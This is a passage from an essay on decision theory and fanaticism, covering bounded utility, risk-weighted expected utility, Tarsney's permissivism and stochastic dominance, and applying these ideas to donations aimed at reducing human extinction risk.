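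How near the agent is to her ceiling may also depend on events she can't affect. If the ceiling applies to all the good lives ever lived, helping hundreds of millions of people out of poverty could be almost worthless because life went well in remote galaxies long ago. Wilkinson similarly objects that an agent who rejects fanaticism may have to study the lives of people in ancient Egypt before deciding which charity to support.

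The exponential function from earlier avoids the simplest version of this problem, since adding a fixed amount to every outcome doesn't change how it ranks the options. But it has no lower limit, so an agent who uses it is fanatical about losses. Only linear and exponential functions give rankings that never depend on a fixed background total, and neither has both an upper and a lower limit. An agent who wants both limits must therefore let distant facts affect some of her choices.

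Beckstead and Thomas show that, under any timid theory, the ranking of two options can depend to an extreme degree on lives that neither option affects. Suppose an agent could create some good lives with a tiny probability, or a trillion times as many with a trillion times the probability. The second option seems obviously better. But suppose another galaxy, which neither option affects, will contain good lives in exactly the circumstances where the second option would succeed. For some numbers, a timid theory will then imply that the second option is no better than the first.

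Tarsney's starship story involves the same kind of dependence. He thinks it reasonable to choose a ship partly because of civilisations beyond anyone's reach, while Beckstead and Thomas find such reasoning strange. Readers who share Tarsney's reaction should find a ceiling easier to accept, while those who side with Beckstead and Thomas have a reason to reconsider fanaticism.

### Weighting the risk instead

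Perhaps an agent can be cautious without a ceiling on utility if she gives less weight to probabilities. In Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, a gamble that yields a prize of utility u with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is worth r(p) × u. The function r expresses her attitude to risk and rises from 0 to 1 as p does. If r(p) is p², she gives a one in a million chance a weight of one in a trillion.

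She then needs a much larger prize to take a long shot, but she is still a fanatic. For a risk-neutral agent to take the one-in-a-million chance, the prize must be worth more than a million times the safe bet. For Buchak's agent, it must be worth more than a trillion times the safe bet. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the theory avoids recklessness only if utility has an upper limit or r(p) is zero for small chances. Setting r(p) to zero amounts to small-probability discounting and has the same problems.

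Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson, who also try to avoid fanaticism, have defended a theory that attaches weights to outcomes. A gamble's value is the average of its utilities, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability times its weight:

V = (p₁w₁u₁ + p₂w₂u₂ + …) / (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

A risk-averse agent gives better outcomes lower weights. Suppose a prize of x has a utility of x and a weight of 1,000/(1,000 + x). However large x is, its weight times its utility stays below 1,000, so a one in a million chance of the prize is never worth more than about a thousandth of a unit. So the agent avoids fanaticism even though her utility has no upper limit.

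With these weights, however, she makes the same choices as someone who maximises expected utility with the bounded function x/(1,000 + x), including the odd refusals near the ceiling. Other weights produce choices that no utility function can match, but an agent who avoids fanaticism and keeps her preferences transitive must still refuse one of the devil's swaps.

Zhao's appeal to the whole series of an agent's choices is a good reply to a risk-averse agent who faces many moderate gambles. But it gives her little reason to accept a chance of 1 in 10^100, because no one could make enough such choices to bring the chance of even a single success close to 1.

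Jacob Barrett replies to the fanatics' case as a whole in *In Defence of Moderation*. He argues that some of their objections damage only the less plausible moderate theories, and that the rest raise problems that fanatics have too. Money pumps support his second claim, since Kosonen's pump works against agents who ignore small chances and the silver and gold tickets work against fanatics. If both sides have such problems, a moderate needn't become a fanatic because of them. But unlike a fanatic, she still has to say which of the devil's swaps she would refuse.

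### Why resisting every small chance leads in a circle

Agents who dislike fanaticism usually want to be allowed to refuse a gamble that will almost certainly fail. They also object to giving up a certain benefit for a minute change in the probability of a prize, even when the prize is already fairly likely, as their candidate's victory is for most voters. Putting a ceiling on utility doesn't always prevent such sacrifices. If humanity will probably have an excellent future, the world's utility is probably near the ceiling already, so saving one more life today adds almost nothing. An agent with bounded utility may then prefer a minute reduction in the risk of extinction to saving 1,000 people for certain.

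To rule out such choices, an agent would need a stronger rule. Under this rule, there is some improvement and some small probability for which she always prefers adding the improvement to every possible outcome over moving that much probability from any outcome to a better one. Tarsney proves that this rule makes her preferences circular if every outcome could be better and she prefers better outcomes to worse ones.

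Suppose an agent always prefers one extra happy year for certain to any change with a probability of one in a million. A die with a million sides will decide how long she lives, and each side currently gives her ten million happy years. A trader offers to add a year to every side and then take a million years from side 1. She accepts, because she gains a year for certain and the loss affects only one side. He makes the same offer for side 2, then side 3, and so on, and she accepts every time. After a million trades, each side has gained and lost a million years, so she is back where she started. If she paid a cent for each trade, she has lost $10,000.

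A smaller threshold makes the circle longer, so a real trader would struggle to exploit her. But her preferences would still be inconsistent, which Tarsney considers more serious than any objection to ordinary bounded utility. His proof doesn't assume that value has a ceiling or that an agent should be risk-neutral.

### A range of permissible attitudes

If rationality forbids both full fanaticism and a blanket refusal to pursue small changes in probability, it may allow many attitudes in between. Tarsney calls this view permissivism. On this view, an agent may maximise the expectation of any bounded utility function that ranks better outcomes higher. She may set the bound so high that she acts like a risk-neutral agent in every choice she makes, or so low that she takes few long shots.

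An agent may also have no settled preference between a long shot and a safe bet. Tarsney recommends this option to people who dislike fanaticism but can't accept circular preferences. It means giving up the completeness axiom, and a familiar objection is that the agent could trade her way to a loss. If she has no preference between a long shot and either $100 or $99, she might swap $100 for the long shot and later swap the long shot for $99.

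Tarsney answers that the agent should plan ahead. If she gives up $100 for the long shot, she must intend not to swap it for $99 afterwards, because planning to swap would leave her with less than the certain $100 she gave up. Her earlier choice therefore determines some of her later preferences. She may still change her mind and end up with $99, but so may someone whose preferences were complete at the start.

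The same requirement limits how fanatical she can be. With the gold ticket, there must be some possible win that she doesn't plan to swap for the new game, though she doesn't have to decide in advance how large it is. She can still rank any finite list of options with finite expected values exactly as a risk-neutral agent would.

A permissivist must accept that a person can give up a wonderful outcome that is certain for a 1 in 10^100 chance of a far better one without being irrational. Many people will think this allows too much, and an official choosing between two programmes may want more guidance than "either is permitted".

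### When the rest of the world tips the balance

Some of that guidance may come from the agent's ignorance about the rest of the world. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) considers an agent who cares about the total value in the universe but doesn't know how much there already is. Her background uncertainty, which is her uncertainty about everything her choice can't affect, can make a long shot stochastically dominant. This means that the long shot is at least as likely as the safe bet to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels.

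This is surprising, because a safe gain of 1 is better than a long shot that fails. But the agent receives the gain on top of an unknown total. If that total could fall anywhere in a huge range, adding 1 only slightly raises her probability of reaching any given level. A small chance of an enormous prize may raise that probability more, at every level.

We can work out how large the chance must be when the background value follows a Laplace distribution with scale s. Its graph is a sharp peak with an exponential curve falling away on each side, and a larger s spreads it out. Let F(x) be the probability that the background value is below x. The safe bet leaves the total below x if the background is below x − 1, which has probability F(x − 1). If the prize is unlimited, the long shot leaves the total below x only when it fails and the background is below x, which has probability (1 − p) × F(x).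 The long shot dominates if, at every x,

(1 − p) × F(x) ≤ F(x − 1)

Below the peak, moving down by 1 always multiplies F by exp(−1/s). The long shot therefore needs

p ≥ 1 − exp(−1/s)

which is about 1/s when s is large. Above the peak, the condition is easier to meet. If s is a billion lives and the safe bet saves one life, the long shot needs about a one in a billion chance.

For a finite prize G, the same method gives

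p ≥ [1 − exp(−1/s)] / [1 − exp(−G/s)]

This is the break-even formula for the agent with utility 1 − exp(−aw), with a stake of 1 and a = 1/s. The spread of the background uncertainty now limits how small a chance the agent must take, as the agent's utility ceiling did before. The table gives results for s = 1 billion and a safe gain of 1.

| Prize | Chance at which expected values are equal | Chance needed for dominance |
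|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 632 million |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 billion |
| Unlimited | any chance | 1 in 1 billion |

For prizes much smaller than s, dominance requires almost exactly what expected value does, even of an agent who is otherwise very risk-averse. For larger prizes, the minimum chance of success at which an agent must take the gamble stops falling as the prize grows. An agent offered a safe bet or a one in 100 billion chance of saving a trillion people may choose either, although the long shot has ten times the expected value.

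These results agree with Tarsney's. He estimates the lowest chance at which dominance is possible as roughly 1 divided by the width of the narrowest range that has a 50% chance of containing the background value. For a Laplace distribution, that width is about 1.39s, so his rule gives 0.72/s, close to the exact figure. He also considers a gamble with a 50% chance of losing one life and a probability p of saving 2,000, for an agent who is 95% sure that the background value lies within 500 lives of zero. The gamble has positive expected value when p exceeds 0.025%, but it dominates doing nothing only when p exceeds about 0.3%. The method above also gives 0.3%. When success saves only two lives, he finds thresholds of 25% and about 25.2%, respectively.

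The shape of the uncertainty matters as well as its spread. If the background value followed a bell curve, the long shot would never dominate, because F(x − 1) becomes a vanishing fraction of F(x) far below the peak. Tarsney argues that the real distribution must have thicker tails. Nobody knows how large the universe is or how many beings live in it. An agent who gives even a little credence to a thick-tailed distribution ends up with thick tails overall, because the thickest tail accounts for nearly all of the average at the extremes. He admits that an infinite universe would complicate this analysis.

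The argument also assumes that the agent cares about total value. Someone who cares only about the difference she makes has no background value to add, so she can refuse the long shot without choosing a dominated option.

Wilkinson points out an awkward consequence for everyone else. Suppose an agent would refuse a long shot if she knew the background value, whatever it was. If she respects dominance, she may still have to accept the long shot while she doesn't know that value. She could then be sure that learning the background value, whatever it was, would change her mind. An agent whose utility is bounded in both directions avoids this, because she would accept the long shot if she knew that the rest of the world was bad enough. Her willingness to let distant facts affect her choices, which seemed to be a defect, keeps her consistent here.

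### Preventing extinction

Tarsney applies this reasoning to extinction risk. Bostrom has estimated that a civilisation spread across space could support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. A 1 in 10^30 chance of securing such a future has an expected value of 10^22 lives. Tarsney conservatively puts the width of the background uncertainty at a billion lives. For dominance to justify giving up the certainty of saving one life, the chance of securing that future would then have to be roughly one in a billion. An agent may therefore decline a 1 in 10^30 chance, despite its expected value.

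Real donors face less extreme odds. Suppose a donor has $3,500, about GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving one life through the best public health programmes. In a forecasting tournament, the median estimate among forecasters with strong records was a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100. Tarsney assumes that a tenth of this risk comes from biotechnology and, following Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, that $250 billion could reduce that part by 1%. If each dollar reduces the risk equally, $3,500 lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 7 trillion.

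If humanity would otherwise survive for a billion years with ten billion people born each century, 10^17 lives are at stake. The donation is then worth about 14,000 lives in expectation, compared with one for the health programme.

The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that surviving this century doesn't guarantee surviving the next. If the risk stayed at 1% in every century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, and only about a trillion lives would be at stake. The donation would be worth 0.14 lives, so the health programme would be better. Background uncertainty couldn't make the donation dominate, because a long shot can never dominate an option with a higher expected value.

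Tarsney replies that the risk may fall sharply once humanity has better technology and has settled other planets, and that it would be overconfident to give this less than a 0.1% chance. On those figures, the donation is again worth about 14 lives in expectation. But its chance of securing the vast future is about 1 in 7 quadrillion, so it would be dominant only if background uncertainty were about 7 quadrillion lives wide. Adding an unlikely but wonderful scenario can restore a high expected value while doing little to make the donation dominant.

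Tarsney gives humanity at least a 1% chance of achieving most of its potential if it survives the century. The $3,500 then has about a 1 in 700 trillion chance of making the difference. Benjamin Todd's more hopeful estimate, that $100 billion could cut the risk by a full percentage point, raises the chance to about 1 in 290 billion. For the donation to dominate, the background uncertainty would have to be 700 trillion lives wide on the cautious estimate or 290 billion on the hopeful one. Tarsney's conservative figure for the width, which includes the welfare of all the animals that have ever lived, falls between the two. He thinks a careful analysis would probably favour preventing extinction, but the result depends on how much a dollar reduces the risk and how uncertain we should be about the value of everything else, and nobody can measure either well.

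The case is much weaker when an act has only a remote connection to extinction. At any moment, a person might be carrying a deadly new virus without symptoms, and humanity's survival might depend on whether she passes it on. With enough future lives at stake, maximising expected value could require her to wear protective equipment to work every day and never eat in a restaurant again. These precautions would be a heavy burden and would reduce the risk by far less than dominance requires, so on Tarsney's view she doesn't have to take them.
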